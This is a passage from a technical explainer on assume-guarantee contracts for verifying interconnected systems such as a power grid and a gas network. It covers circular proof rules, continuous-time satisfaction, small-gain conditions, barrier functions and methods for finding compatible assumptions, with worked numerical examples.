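A deadline would turn each promise into a safety property, which the induction can handle, but it wouldn't give either network a way to start without the other. Suppose each network promises full supply by hour six, assuming that the other does the same. Under a one-step-longer contract, the grid has to meet its deadline if the gas network has not missed its own by hour five. The gas network can't miss an hour-six deadline by hour five, so the grid has to reach full supply by hour six whether or not any gas has arrived. A grid that can't start without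 gas can't meet this contract, and its engineers will discover this when they try to prove it, before a blackout happens. One of the networks then needs some way to start by itself.

Engineers need a different kind of argument to prove liveness, which means that something eventually happens. In *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples*, Misra, Chandy and Smith (1982) used induction on the number of messages to prove safety, but for liveness they borrowed techniques from proofs that a program terminates. Such proofs typically use a number that falls at every step and can't fall for ever. When engineers restore a power grid, this might be the number of districts still without power.

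### When time has no next step

Shortfalls of gas and electricity vary continuously, and in continuous time there is no "next step" for a guarantee to cover. Saoud, Girard and Fribourg (2021), in *Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems*, show what can go wrong with a component whose state *x* starts at 0 and grows at the rate √*w*, where *w* is the input. (Here *x* is not the electricity shortfall.) The state stays at 0 if the input does, so the component satisfies a contract that promises an output of 0 as long as the input is 0.

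Now connect the output back to the input, so that

d*x*/d*t* = √*x*, with *x*(0) = 0.

One solution is that *x* stays at 0. Another is *x* = *t*²/4, which also starts at 0 but grows without limit. At every moment after the start, both the assumption and the guarantee have already failed, so the guarantee never fails before the assumption. The second solution disappears if the output reaches the input only after a delay, however short, or if the component passes on its output only at separate sampling times.

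Saoud and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways of satisfying a contract. A component satisfies it *weakly* if, whenever the assumption has held up to time *t*, the guarantee has also held up to time *t*. It satisfies the contract *strongly* if the guarantee holds at the start and, whenever the assumption has held up to time *t*, the guarantee holds up to some later time *t* + δ, where δ can vary with *t* but must be positive. Weak satisfaction is enough when reliance runs in only one direction. When components rely on each other in a cycle, at least one component in each cycle must satisfy its contract strongly, and the others need only weak satisfaction.

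In a cycle, a guarantee that has held at every moment before *t* must also hold at *t*. For continuous quantities, "at most 6" meets this condition but "below 6" does not, because a shortfall can be below 6 at every earlier moment and reach 6 at *t*. In the proof, suppose all the guarantees have held at every moment before some time *T*. By this condition they also hold at *T*, and by strong satisfaction they hold for a short time after *T*. So there can't be a last time up to which they hold.

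Another example shows why it matters whether a bound is "at most 1" or "below 1". A component passes its input to its output unchanged, and promises an output strictly between −1 and 1 as long as its input is in that range. Since the signal is continuous, an output inside the range stays there at least briefly, so the component satisfies its contract strongly. But if its output is fed back as its input, any continuous signal that starts at 0 is possible, including one that rises past 1. Including the endpoints in the range reveals the problem, because a signal at exactly 1 can leave the range immediately, so the component no longer satisfies the contract strongly.

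Engineers can avoid calculating δ by proving the guarantee under an assumption slightly wider than the neighbour's promise. The grid engineers could prove that *x* stays within 6 as long as *y* stays within 8.5, although the gas network promises 8. If *y* changes continuously, it takes some time to get from 8 to 8.5, and the grid's guarantee holds in the meantime. *Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) uses the same method, with a stricter continuity condition, to obtain a δ that is the same at every moment. The method fails if *y* can jump, as it might when a pipeline ruptures.

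Some models don't need the stronger condition. Saoud and colleagues show that weak satisfaction is enough, even in cycles, for contracts that keep variables within fixed sets, provided the model's rates of change are *Lipschitz* and it meets some other technical conditions. Lipschitz means that a small change in the state or the input changes the rates by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The square root in the example isn't Lipschitz because it is infinitely steep at 0, where a tiny input has a disproportionate effect.

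For some other models, *Sufficient Conditions for Robust Safety in Differential Inclusions Using Barrier Functions* (2022) shows that a component strongly satisfies its contract if it is robust, meaning that it would stay safe even under small disturbances. Real networks also have circuit breakers and valves that switch suddenly. *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) covers systems that combine continuous change with jumps, and its rule for feedback again requires strong satisfaction and limits of the "at most" kind.

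### Safe pairs that separate checks reject

These rules are *sound*, meaning that they never prove anything false. Engineers would also like a *complete* rule, one that never rejects a safe pair of components. In 2003 Maier proved that no circular rule can be both sound and complete if it checks the components only separately.

The theorem covers rules that consist of premises and a side condition. The premises alone don't imply the conclusion, as in the example with the lights, so the side condition has to exclude the cases where the premises are true but the conclusion is false. Maier calls such a rule compositional if no premise mentions both components and the side condition combines a fixed number of checks, each of which applies to only one component and has finitely many possible results. The rule is complete if its side condition holds whenever the premises and the conclusion are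 true.

The proof uses an infinite series of machines numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Machine *i* can either idle forever or idle for exactly *i* hours and then start a dangerous process. The process runs only if two connected machines start it in the same hour, so a pair is safe exactly when its numbers differ. There are only finitely many combinations of verdicts, so two different machines, say 3 and 17, must get the same verdicts when they are the first of the pair. A complete rule must accept machine 3 paired with machine 17, because that pair is safe. But pairing machine 17 with a copy of itself gives the same verdicts as that pair, so the rule also accepts this dangerous pair.

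The theorem requires an infinite collection of possible systems in which every pair has the same set of behaviours in common. The numbered machines are such a collection, and building it takes only two distinguishable events, idling and running, so nearly every realistic setting meets this condition. Maier shows that the "one step longer" rule is among the incomplete ones. A connection between two domains may therefore still be safe when separate checks fail to approve it. Maier considers this acceptable for automatic tools, which can't handle large joint models, but suggests that people who write proofs by hand might prefer a complete rule that involves examining both components.

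Namjoshi and Trefler study a different kind of completeness. They ask whether one can always complete the proof by adding promises, whereas Maier's definition takes the stated promises as fixed. In their example, two programs, each with a left and a right hand, juggle four tokens. At every step, each left hand takes what the other program's right hand held, and each right hand takes what its own program's left hand held. All four hands start full, so they stay full.

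Suppose the engineers want to prove that both left hands are always full. The promise "my left hand is full" isn't enough, because each left hand depends on the other program's right hand, which neither contract covers. Once each program also promises that its right hand is full, the induction works. The two networks could have the same problem. If next hour's power depends on how much gas is stored in the pipes, a limit on this hour's shortfall may not be enough, and the gas network would also have to promise a minimum stock.

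Namjoshi and Trefler show that several established rules, including one by Abadi and Lamport, fail to prove some true statements. They then give a circular rule that allows extra promises and prove it both sound and complete. If the assumption about the outside world mentions only interface variables, the extra promises need to mention only those variables too. The owners of separate domains then don't have to reveal what happens behind their interfaces.

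The proof of completeness uses a promise that describes everything a component can do at its interface, which can be very complicated. The theorem therefore shows that a suitable promise exists, but not that it is easy to find or check. Namjoshi and Trefler also show how to translate any proof by their circular rule into a non-circular one, and back. A non-circular proof for the two networks would first establish the grid's whole conditional promise as a fact about the grid, then use that fact in the proof about the gas network. Circular rules therefore don't make more statements provable, but they are convenient for engineers whose components pass things back and forth.

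### Certifying the wiring

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, certify the connections between components as well as the components. They describe each component as a Moore machine, which has a state *s*, a rule *u* that computes the next state from the present state and an input *i*, and a rule *v* that computes the output from the state. Let φ describe the safe states, α the assumption about inputs and γ the guarantee about outputs. A component has a certificate if

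φ(*s*) and α(*i*) imply φ(*u*(*s*, *i*)), and φ(*s*) implies γ(*v*(*s*)).

In words, a safe state and an acceptable input lead to another safe state, and every safe state produces an acceptable output. This makes φ an invariant as long as the inputs are acceptable. The output depends only on the present state, so an input can't affect it until the next step. The machine's definition therefore includes the delay that circular reasoning needs.

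The wiring has its own certificate, with two conditions:

- The guarantees of the inner components together imply the guarantee of the whole.
- The guarantees of the inner components and the assumption of the whole together imply every inner component's assumption.

If the wiring and all the components have certificates, so does the connected system. Suppose the grid assumes that *y* ≤ 8 and that customers' demand stays below a stated peak, while the gas network assumes only that *x* ≤ 6. The connected system then assumes only the limit on demand. That limit and the guarantees *x* ≤ 6 and *y* ≤ 8 together imply both networks' assumptions, so the wiring passes. If the gas network guaranteed only *y* ≤ 9, the wiring would fail, even if *y* never exceeded 5. The certificates don't establish that the networks start in safe states, so somebody has to check this separately.

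The conditions on the wiring resemble those in Abadi and Lamport's theorem. But Capucci and Myers treat the wiring as a mathematical object in its own right, so engineers can combine certified wirings into larger ones and reuse them. Their framework also covers machines that behave randomly and systems that change continuously. For separately owned domains, this approach suggests that each owner could certify its own domain, and somebody who runs none of them could certify the wiring from the published contracts.

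A further rule lets engineers certify a simplified model and carry the result over to a detailed one, provided they have a map from detailed states to simplified states that matches how both models evolve. A grid operator could then prove safety with a few aggregate variables, as long as the detailed grid follows the aggregate model. Capucci and Myers leave practical implementations and an extension from safety to more general properties of whole histories to future work.

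Capucci and Myers extend the method to stability using *Lyapunov functions*. A Lyapunov function assigns a number to every state, with 0 only at the equilibrium, and a bound on how fast that number changes shows that the system settles after a disturbance. Here α, γ and φ are numerical functions, and the conditions are inequalities instead of implications. For a component with state *x* and input *a*, the certificate requires the rate of change of φ(*x*) to be at most α(*a*) − κ(φ(*x*)), so the input can push the number up while the component's own dynamics, represented by κ, pull it down. Connecting components reduces this downward pull by an amount called the *slack*, and the slacks add up as more connections are made. The connected system is stable if enough pull remains. They work this out for two components in series and note that checking the slack is not trivial in general.

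## Bounding feedback between physical systems

A contract can also state how strongly a component responds to its neighbours, as the stability certificates of Capucci and Myers do, instead of fixing one limit in advance. Suppose the grid engineers prove that next hour's electricity shortfall is at most half of this hour's gas shortfall, plus 2 points for storms, breakdowns and other causes outside the pair. The gas engineers prove a similar bound:

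- Grid: *x*ₙ₊₁ ≤ 0.5*y*ₙ + 2
- Gas network: *y*ₙ₊₁ ≤ 0.8*x*ₙ + 3

A component's *gain* is the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks as it passes through. The grid's gain here is 0.5, and the gas network's is 0.8.

### Limits that support each other

The engineers need a limit *X* on the electricity shortfall and a limit *Y* on the gas shortfall such that each network stays within its own limit as long as the other does:

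0.5*Y* + 2 ≤ *X* and 0.8*X* + 3 ≤ *Y*.

Both conditions hold with equality at the tightest limits. Substituting the second into the first gives *X* = 0.4*X* + 3.5, so *X* is about 5.8 and *Y* about 7.7. The limits of 6 and 8 from the earlier contracts also work, because 0.5 × 8 + 2 = 6 and 0.8 × 6 + 3 = 7.8, which is below 8. By the same induction as before, shortfalls that start within these limits stay within them.

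The inequalities also cover recovery, which the fixed contracts did not address. Suppose a storm pushes both shortfalls to 20 percent and the inequalities still hold at that level. An hour later, *x* is at most 12 and *y* is at most 19. After nine hours, *x* is back within 6 and *y* within 8. Every two hours, the excess over the tightest limits shrinks to at most 0.4 times its previous value, where 0.4 is the product of the two gains.

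If a cold spell makes the grid more dependent on gas and raises its gain to 1.5, the product of the gains becomes 1.2. Consistent limits would then have to satisfy *X* ≥ 1.2*X* + 6.5, which is impossible for any finite shortfall. Even if both networks start with no shortage, the bound on *x* passes 10 percent in the fourth hour and 100 percent in the sixteenth. Each network still matches its own model. The grid keeps *x* within 8 whenever *y* stays within 4, and the gas network has not changed. Neither team could find the problem by rechecking its own proof, because the problem arises only from the feedback between the two networks.

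In general, let the grid have gain *a* and outside disturbance *b*, and let the gas network have gain *c* and outside disturbance *d*. If *b* and *d* are positive, finite limits exist exactly when *ac* < 1, and the tightest ones are

*X* = (*b* + *ad*)/(1 − *ac*) and *Y* = (*d* + *bc*)/(1 − *ac*).

Control engineers call *ac* < 1 the *small-gain condition*. When it holds, limits exist, but they may be too loose to be useful. With a grid gain of 1.2, the product is 0.96 and the condition holds, but the formula only limits the electricity shortfall to 140 percent. The grid's gain must be at most 0.73 to keep the shortfall within the 10 percent the engineers originally wanted.

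With more than two networks, checking them in pairs isn't enough. Suppose electricity, gas and water networks each respond to both of the others with a gain of 0.6. The product of the gains for any pair is 0.36, which is below 1. But because each network responds to both of the others at once, a common limit *X* would have to satisfy *X* ≥ 0.6*X* + 0.6*X* + *b*, which is impossible if *b* is positive. Giving the networks different limits doesn't help, since adding the three conditions gives the same contradiction for the sum of the limits. Somebody therefore has to collect the gains of all the networks and test them together. For linear gains, the test is whether the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of gains is below 1.

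### Proving a bound for real dynamics

Engineers usually start from differential equations and have to derive the inequalities. One way is to find an *invariant set*, a set of states that the component can't leave as long as its inputs satisfy the assumption. The engineer checks that at every point on the edge of the set, under every allowed input, the state moves inwards or along the edge. Saoud and colleagues prove that a component satisfies its contract exactly when it has such a set, provided that the contract keeps variables within fixed sets and the model's rates of change are Lipschitz. An engineer who looks only for invariant sets therefore doesn't miss any component that meets its contract. Weak satisfaction is also enough for such models, even in a loop, because all the components can stay in their own invariant sets at once.

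A *barrier function* is a convenient way to describe an invariant set and prove that nothing leaves it. It is a function *h* of the state that is at least 0 inside the set and negative outside. The engineer shows that for every allowed input

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*a* · *h*,

where *a* is a positive constant. As *h* gets closer to 0, it can fall only more and more slowly, so it never becomes negative. For example, let the grid follow d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + 0.5*y* + 2 and take *h* = 6 − *x*. While *y* is at most 8, *x* rises at a rate of at most 6 − *x*, so d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*h* and the condition holds with *a* = 1. The shortfall can approach 6 percent but never pass it.

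For larger models, a computer can search for the barrier function. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (Tan, Papachristodoulou and Dimarogonas, 2023) describes components by polynomials and looks for a polynomial *h* that satisfies the condition. It shows that an expression is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. This method works well for a few variables but quickly becomes too slow as their number grows, which is a reason to compute a separate barrier function for each component.

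Barrier functions and invariant sets establish fixed limits. *Input-to-state stability* gives a gain as well. A component has this property if its state *s* satisfies

|*s*(*t*)| ≤ β(|*s*(0)|, *t*) + γ(largest input so far),

where β fades to zero with time and γ is zero when the input is zero. The first term describes how the component recovers from a bad start, and the second how much it responds to its neighbours. In the grid equation above, the shortfall at time *t* is at most e⁻ᵗ*x*(0) + 0.5 × (largest *y* so far) + 2. The gain of 0.5 reappears, with an extra 2 for the outside disturbance.

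The function γ need not be a straight line, since spinning reserves absorb a small gas shortage but not a large one. For two components with such curved gains, the small-gain condition in its simplest form is

γ₁(γ₂(*r*)) < *r* for every *r* > 0,

so a disturbance of any size must come back smaller after one trip round the loop. If it holds only up to some size *r*, the proof covers only shocks that keep the system below that size. This is a likely situation for infrastructure with limited reserves.

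The full small-gain condition is stronger than safety alone requires. *Input-to-State Safety and Small-Gain Theorems for Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems* (2026) imposes a small-gain condition only near the boundary of the safe region. Two components can amplify each other's disturbances well inside that region and still be safe, provided the amplification stops before either reaches the boundary.

*Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (Takayama, Iovine and colleagues, 2026) uses both invariance and input-to-state stability to connect a slow planner to a fast controller. The test case is an energy store in which a supercapacitor absorbs quick disturbances while a battery follows a slower target. The controller keeps the store within its safe set whatever the planner commands. The planner treats the difference between its predictions and the store's real behaviour as a bounded disturbance.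 Because the planner is itself input-to-state stable, it still gets close to the target despite this disturbance.

### Contracts with adjustable limits

Each of the two inequalities for *x* and *y* is a family of contracts, since it gives a different guarantee for every limit that the neighbour might stay within. Kim, Arcak and Seshia (2017) generalized this idea in *A Small Gain Theorem for Parametric Assume-Guarantee Contracts*. In a parametric contract, a parameter *p* describes how badly the neighbour might behave, and a function λ maps *p* to the parameter of the component's own guarantee. For the grid, *p* is the limit on *y* and λ(*p*) = 0.5*p* + 2.

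The proof starts from the fact that no shortfall can exceed 100 percent, then tightens that limit by applying each network's bound in turn. If *y* is at most 100, then *x* is at most 52, so *y* is at most 44.6, so *x* is at most 24.3, and so on. If both networks start within the tightest limits, each of these bounds holds for all time, and the bounds converge to 5.8 for *x* and 7.7 for *y*. The argument doesn't need an hour's delay. If each network reacted within the same hour, the earlier fixed contracts couldn't exclude a solution such as *x* = 50 and *y* = 60, but the gain bound excludes it because a gas shortfall of 60 allows an electricity shortfall of at most 32.

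Saoud and colleagues object that the theorem avoids the main difficulty of circular reasoning by requiring one limit that holds regardless of what the other component does. This requirement is harmless for quantities with a physical maximum, such as a percentage shortfall, but matters more for quantities that a model allows to grow without limit. For those, Saoud and colleagues prove a continuous-time version in which a component's output returns as its input. If the component's gain γ is below 1, its outside disturbance contributes at most β, and its continuous output starts within β/(1 − γ), then the output never exceeds that value.

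The parameters can also describe something that keeps recurring, rather than a limit on a quantity at every moment. The main example concerns traffic. Kim's thesis, *Constructive Formal Control Synthesis through Abstraction and Decomposition* (2019), points out that the state of California controls the ramp meters that let cars onto freeways, while cities control the traffic lights on nearby streets. A queue at a ramp can block the streets behind it. A study that Kim cites found that drivers at one such intersection in San Jose spent less time waiting once its lights took account of the queue on the ramp.

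In the worked example, cars travel from one stretch of freeway to a second, but congestion spreads backwards, so each stretch affects the other. Demand is the number of cars ready to move from the first stretch to the second in five minutes, and supply is the number for which the second has room. Let *d* be an upper bound on demand and 10 − *s* a lower bound on supply. A bound holds "repeatedly" if it is met within ten minutes of each of the first four time steps. Under the first stretch's contract, if supply is repeatedly at least 10 − *s*, then demand is repeatedly at most 0.9*s* + 4. Under the second's, if demand is repeatedly at most *d*, then supply is repeatedly at least 10 − 0.2*d*.

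The product of the gains is 0.18, and iterating around the loop gives *d* ≈ 4.9 and *s* ≈ 1.0. Congestion between the two stretches therefore clears repeatedly, although it may still occur. Kim searched for violations of each contract with an optimisation program and found none. The result covers only about the first half hour and assumes nearly empty roads at the start and few cars at the ramps.

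The theorem also requires that a small change in the parameter cause only a small change in the allowed behaviour. This can fail if the allowed states form several separate regions, since a slightly stricter threshold may remove a whole region. Kim avoids the problem by restricting the formulas that a contract can use.

Al Khatib and Zamani (2020) build on these contracts in *Controller synthesis for interconnected systems using parametric assume-guarantee contracts*. They design a controller for each component so that the component meets its contract, then check a similar condition on the sequence of parameters. *Safety-Critical Control Synthesis for network systems with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) extends the contracts to whole networks and combines them with barrier functions.

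### Safe networks that fail the test

A worst-case bound doesn't account for when a disturbance happens. Suppose the only outside disturbance is a pipeline fault that reduces the gas network's supply by 3 points in a single hour, and the gains are 0.5 and 0.8 as before. If both networks start with full supply, then *y* is 3 in that hour, *x* is at most 1.5 in the next, *y* is at most 1.2 in the hour after, and the effect shrinks toward zero. But the bound *y*ₙ₊₁ ≤ 0.8*x*ₙ + 3 allows a new fault every hour, so the tightest limits it gives are 2.5 for *x* and 5 for *y*. If a hospital needs *x* to stay within 2, the connected networks are safe, but this bound is too loose to prove it.

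Worst-case bounds also leave out the sign of a disturbance. Let *u* and *v* be the deviations of electricity and gas from their planned supply margins, where a positive number is a shortage and a negative one a surplus. A power shortage may stop factories that burn gas, which leaves more gas for everyone else:

*u*ₙ₊₁ = 0.5*u*ₙ + 0.6*v*ₙ and *v*ₙ₊₁ = 0.5*v*ₙ − 0.6*u*ₙ.

If the contracts keep only the sizes of the deviations, each network has a gain of 0.6/(1 − 0.5) = 1.2. The product of the gains is 1.44, which exceeds 1, so the small-gain test fails. The deviations still die out, because *u*² + *v*² falls by 39 percent every hour. With a plus sign instead of the minus, the same two networks would be dangerous, because equal shortages would grow by 10 percent an hour. A contract that states only sizes can't distinguish these cases, because the sizes are the same in both.

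Tan and colleagues stress that a network their algorithm fails to certify may still be safe. Their convoy example also shows how worst-case allowances add up. The last of three followers tolerates a difference of up to 0.86, in the model's units, between the speed of the car ahead and the leader's speed, but the first follower tolerates only 0.14. The proof still succeeds because the car ahead of the first follower is the leader, so the difference is zero, but a much longer convoy might fail the test even if it were safe. Takayama and colleagues similarly report that their timing condition, which requires the planner to leave the controller enough time to settle between commands, was stricter than necessary in the energy store because the controller already corrected for the known load.

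### What a richer interface costs

*Compositional Synthesis for Linear Systems via Convex Optimization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) accounts for timing by using assumptions that give a separate set of possible disturbances for each time step. The grid's contract could then assume a gas shortfall of at most 3 in the hour of the fault, 0 in the next hour and 1.2 in the one after, and the hospital's requirement would hold. The owners would need to agree on these limits and on when the timetable starts. If the fault can happen at any hour, someone has to detect it and tell the other network's owner, so the connection needs more communication as well as a longer contract.

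Contracts can also keep the sign of an interaction. In *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026), each component has its own barrier function and a matrix that describes how its inputs and its own state act together. If the matrices satisfy a joint condition, the sum of the barrier functions is a barrier function for the whole system. Such matrices would help in the example with *u* and *v*, where the formulas for the next *u*² and *v*² contain the terms 0.6*uv* and −0.6*uv*. A matrix can record both terms, which cancel when the formulas are added. Checking the joint condition requires every component's matrix, so if the owner of one domain changes its matrix, the calculation has to be repeated for all of them.

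*Behavioural assume-guarantee contracts for linear dynamical systems* (Shali, van der Schaft and Besselink, 2021) uses systems of linear differential equations as the assumption and the guarantee. In its example, one car follows another at a distance proportional to its own speed. The contract assumes only that the leader's speed is the rate of change of its position, which is true of any car. It guarantees that errors in the distance decay at a set rate. Engineers can check this by algebra on the coefficients, without solving the equations. Since the follower is also a car, another car can follow it under the same contract.

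Such contracts describe motion precisely, but they can't express the bound that *x* is at most 6, because any history that satisfies their equations still satisfies them when multiplied by ten. They could therefore supplement the limits on shortfalls but not replace them. Shali and colleagues also left composition to future work. *Series composition of simulation-based assume-guarantee contracts for linear dynamical systems* (2022) defines composition for a related kind of contract when one system feeds the next, but two networks that supply each other need a rule for feedback.

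Contracts can also change during operation. Kim argues that fixed contracts are needlessly cautious because they ignore current conditions, and proposes a coordinator that switches between contracts the components have already shown they can meet. Limits can then be looser on a quiet day and stricter during rush hour, but the separately controlled parts depend on a common coordinator.

### The size of the verified systems

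The systems in these papers are far smaller than a national grid. Kim's freeway has ten road segments, and the convoy of Tan and colleagues has four cars, including the leader. The energy store of Takayama and colleagues has one battery and one supercapacitor. Many of the other examples, including those of Saoud and colleagues, have only one or two equations and mainly illustrate the theorems.

Tan and colleagues also treat a ring of identical heated rooms. Each room exchanges heat only with its two neighbours, so one small problem with three temperatures covers them all, however many rooms there are. The published parameters appear to contain a mistake. They are meant to keep every room between 20 and 30 degrees, but when all rooms are at 25 degrees, the heaters are off and every room loses heat to the outside. The heaters are too weak to stop the temperature from then falling below 20.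 The saving in computation doesn't depend on these parameters, but it requires the connected systems to be identical, and a grid, a gas network and a laboratory are different from one another.

*From Formal Methods to Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (2025) uses data to construct a certificate for each component of a system whose equations are unknown, then joins the certificates with a small-gain condition. But the condition has to hold for the network's actual connections, which change when operators open lines or switch suppliers. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists data-driven certificates for networks with unknown and changing connections as a problem for future research.

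## Finding assumptions that the neighbours can keep

The limits of 6 and 8 percent made the grid and gas contracts fit together, but somebody has to find such limits first. Domain owners often know what they need to promise but still have to work out what to assume. Suppose the bounds are *x*ₙ₊₁ ≤ 0.5*y*ₙ + 2 for the grid and *y*ₙ₊₁ ≤ 0.8*x*ₙ + 3 for the gas network, and the grid engineers want to promise that *x* never exceeds 6.

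Assuming only that *y* stays within 20 is too weak for the grid's proof, because *x* could then reach 12. Assuming that *y* stays within 5 keeps *x* within 4.5, so the proof succeeds with room to spare, but this assumption is too strong for the gas network to meet. Even with *x* at 4.5, the gas network's own bound lets *y* reach 6.6. Only limits on *y* between about 7.7 and 8 work. If the grid had to guarantee only *x* ≤ 10, any limit between about 7.7 and 16 would work, and if it had to guarantee *x* ≤ 5, none would.

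### Working up from zero

The engineers can start with the most optimistic assumption, that the other network never runs short, and correct it in rounds. In every round, each team assumes what the other promised in the round before.

| Round | Grid assumes | Grid promises | Gas network assumes | Gas network promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *y* = 0 | *x* ≤ 2 | *x* = 0 | *y* ≤ 3 |
| 2 | *y* ≤ 3 | *x* ≤ 3.5 | *x* ≤ 2 | *y* ≤ 4.6 |
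| 3 | *y* ≤ 4.6 | *x* ≤ 4.3 | *x* ≤ 3.5 | *y* ≤ 5.8 |
| 4 | *y* ≤ 5.8 | *x* ≤ 4.9 | *x* ≤ 4.3 | *y* ≤ 6.4 |
| Limit | *y* ≤ 7.7 | *x* ≤ 5.8 | *x* ≤ 5.8 | *y* ≤ 7.7 |

No round before the limit proves anything about the connected pair, because each network still assumes a smaller shortfall than the other guarantees. The guarantees approach 5.8 and 7.7 but never reach them. The engineers can stop after a few rounds, raise the values to a pair such as 6 and 8, and check that pair directly. Kim, Arcak and Seshia instead started from a shortfall of 100 percent and iterated downward, and every intermediate limit was already valid.

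### Working down from the requirements

The search from zero finds the tightest limits that fit together. Engineers may prefer the loosest, which leave each network as much freedom as the requirements allow. Monir, Ait Si and colleagues (2025), in *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, look for these by asking how much disturbance each component can take while still meeting its requirement. They call this its resilience, and treat everything that arrives from the neighbours as disturbance. For the two networks, the steps are:

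1. The grid engineers compute the largest gas shortfall at which the grid still meets its requirement. This becomes the grid's assumption.
2. The gas engineers add that limit to their own requirements. They then compute the largest electricity shortfall at which the gas network can still meet all of them.
3. The grid engineers add this second limit to their requirements, and both teams repeat the steps until nothing changes.

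Suppose the requirements are *x* ≤ 10 and *y* ≤ 20. The grid can tolerate a gas shortfall of up to 16, so the gas network now has to keep *y* within 16. It can do this as long as *x* stays within 16.25. The grid already has to keep *x* within 10, so that requirement stays the same and the search ends.

With a requirement of *x* ≤ 5, the same steps fail. The grid can tolerate a gas shortfall of up to 6, and the gas network can stay within that limit only if *x* ≤ 3.75. To meet that bound, the grid needs *y* ≤ 3.5, which the gas network can guarantee only if *x* ≤ 0.6. The grid can't guarantee that even with a perfect gas supply, because storms and breakdowns alone can cause a shortfall of 2 points.

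Monir and colleagues apply the method to requirements over a fixed number of time steps, including reaching a target at a given step. Their largest example is a small direct-current network with two power sources and three loads. Each unit's voltage must be within 45 volts of the nominal 450 at the fifteenth step. The tolerances they computed range from 24.7 for one load to 75.7 for another. In four simulated runs of the connected network, every voltage ended up in the required range.

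This method represents disturbances as a ball around zero, so if a component can tolerate a large surplus but only a small shortage, the method uses the smaller tolerance for both. When a component has several neighbours, the method divides its tolerance among them using fixed weights, and badly chosen weights can make the assumptions stricter than necessary.

Tan and colleagues have the components negotiate contracts directly, without a central optimiser that needs information about the whole system. Each component first computes the strongest influence from its neighbours that it can withstand, then the smallest region in which it can guarantee to stay under that influence. In both calculations the region's shape is fixed and only its size varies, so the best size can be found by repeatedly halving an interval. If a component's guarantee doesn't fit within its neighbour's assumption, it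 recomputes with a smaller target region.

The negotiation is simplest when dependencies run in one direction. If a grid supplies a hospital and a laboratory, each specifies the largest shortfall it can withstand. The grid has to meet the stricter limit, so it calculates what it needs from its own suppliers and passes that demand upstream. Tan and colleagues compare this to clients giving specifications to contractors. Each component has to calculate only once. In a loop, a demand can return to the component that made it and be stricter than before, as in the example with *x* ≤ 5.

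### Learning from counterexamples

Some useful assumptions restrict the pattern of events rather than a number. Suppose a laboratory's containment fans can run on a battery for two hours, and the battery recharges fully in any hour with power. The total number of outage hours in a year then matters little, as long as there are never three in a row.

In *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification*, Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003) showed how a computer can learn assumptions. People had previously written them by hand, and the difficulty of doing so had limited the practical impact of assume-guarantee reasoning. The method covers safety properties of components with finitely many states. It expresses each assumption as a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a sequence of events at the interface and accepts or rejects it.

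The learning algorithm, L*, which Dana Angluin originally developed, asks whether particular sequences are acceptable. A simulation of the laboratory answers each question. Once the algorithm has enough answers, it proposes the smallest automaton that fits them, and a model checker tests the proposal in two steps:

- It checks whether the fans keep running whenever the power supply satisfies the proposed assumption. If they don't, the assumption is too weak. The checker returns a sequence of outages that stops the fans, and the next proposal must exclude it.
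- If the fans do keep running, it checks whether the grid always satisfies the assumption. If so, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the checker returns a sequence of outages that the grid can produce but the assumption forbids.

In the last case, the computer replays the sequence on the laboratory's model. If the fans stop, the connected system is unsafe. If they keep running, the assumption was too strong, and the next proposal must allow that sequence.

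In the example, the algorithm first proposes that any sequence is acceptable, since one hour without power does no harm. The checker returns a counterexample with three such hours in a row. After further queries, the algorithm builds an automaton that counts consecutive hours without power and rejects the third. This is the weakest assumption that keeps the fans running, but the search often ends before reaching it, because the grid may already satisfy a stronger one. Cobleigh and colleagues tried the method on control software for K9, an experimental NASA Mars rover.

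Each check involves the model of only one component, so two owners could run the checks separately and exchange only proposals and counterexamples. But the proof isn't circular, so the second step has to show that the grid satisfies the assumption without assuming anything about the laboratory. For the grid and the gas network, a plain limit on *y* would not be enough, because the gas network can't keep it unconditionally. The learned assumption would have to describe how gas shortages follow power shortages, and might need a very large automaton. Elkader, Grumberg, Păsăreanu and Shoham automated a circular form of the reasoning in 2018. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) applied assume-guarantee reasoning to the search for invariants.

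### Conditions that neither component states

Sometimes two contracts are compatible only if some condition holds in the world outside both of them. Narter and colleagues found such a condition in their emergency brake. The part that issues speed commands may order less than 2 metres per second when an obstacle is between 15 and 20 metres away. But the vehicle's contract assumes that any command to keep moving is for at least 2 metres per second, and this conflict isn't stated in either contract.

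When the program composed the two contracts, it added the assumption that whenever there is no warning, the nearest obstacle on the road is at least 20 metres away. This is the weakest condition under which every such command suits the vehicle. An engineer can now ask whether real roads satisfy it or one of the components has to change.

The program also computed what a replacement for the commanding part would have to do. The replacement must never command a speed (in metres per second) higher than the distance to the obstacle (in metres) minus 1.5, and while the road is clear it must repeatedly command at least 2 metres per second. The existing part already meets these requirements. The two computations took about a second in total.

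### When a search is sure to succeed

For the two networks, the search from zero always shows whether suitable limits exist. It starts below every pair of limits that fit together, and assuming a smaller shortfall never leads to a larger promise, so no round can go above any such pair. If the limit on *x* passes 10 in some round, then no pair that fits together keeps *x* within 10. This happens after the cold spell that raises the grid's gain to 1.5.

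The learning method also always finishes with the right answer, either a proof or a real failure. This doesn't contradict Maier's theorem about separate checks, because the method constructs new assumptions and tests them against both components. If the smallest automaton for the weakest assumption has *n* states, the algorithm makes at most *n* − 1 wrong proposals. For the laboratory *n* is 4, but for realistic components it may be enormous.

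Tan and colleagues prove that their negotiation finds compatible contracts, if any exist, when dependence between components runs in only one direction. For identical components, it finds a contract that all of them can share, if one exists, but the calculation may converge only in the limit, so stopping at a time limit may not show whether there is one. Both results apply only to contracts of the fixed shapes that the method considers. For different components that depend on each other in a loop, such as a grid and a gas network, they prove only that any contracts the negotiation returns are valid.

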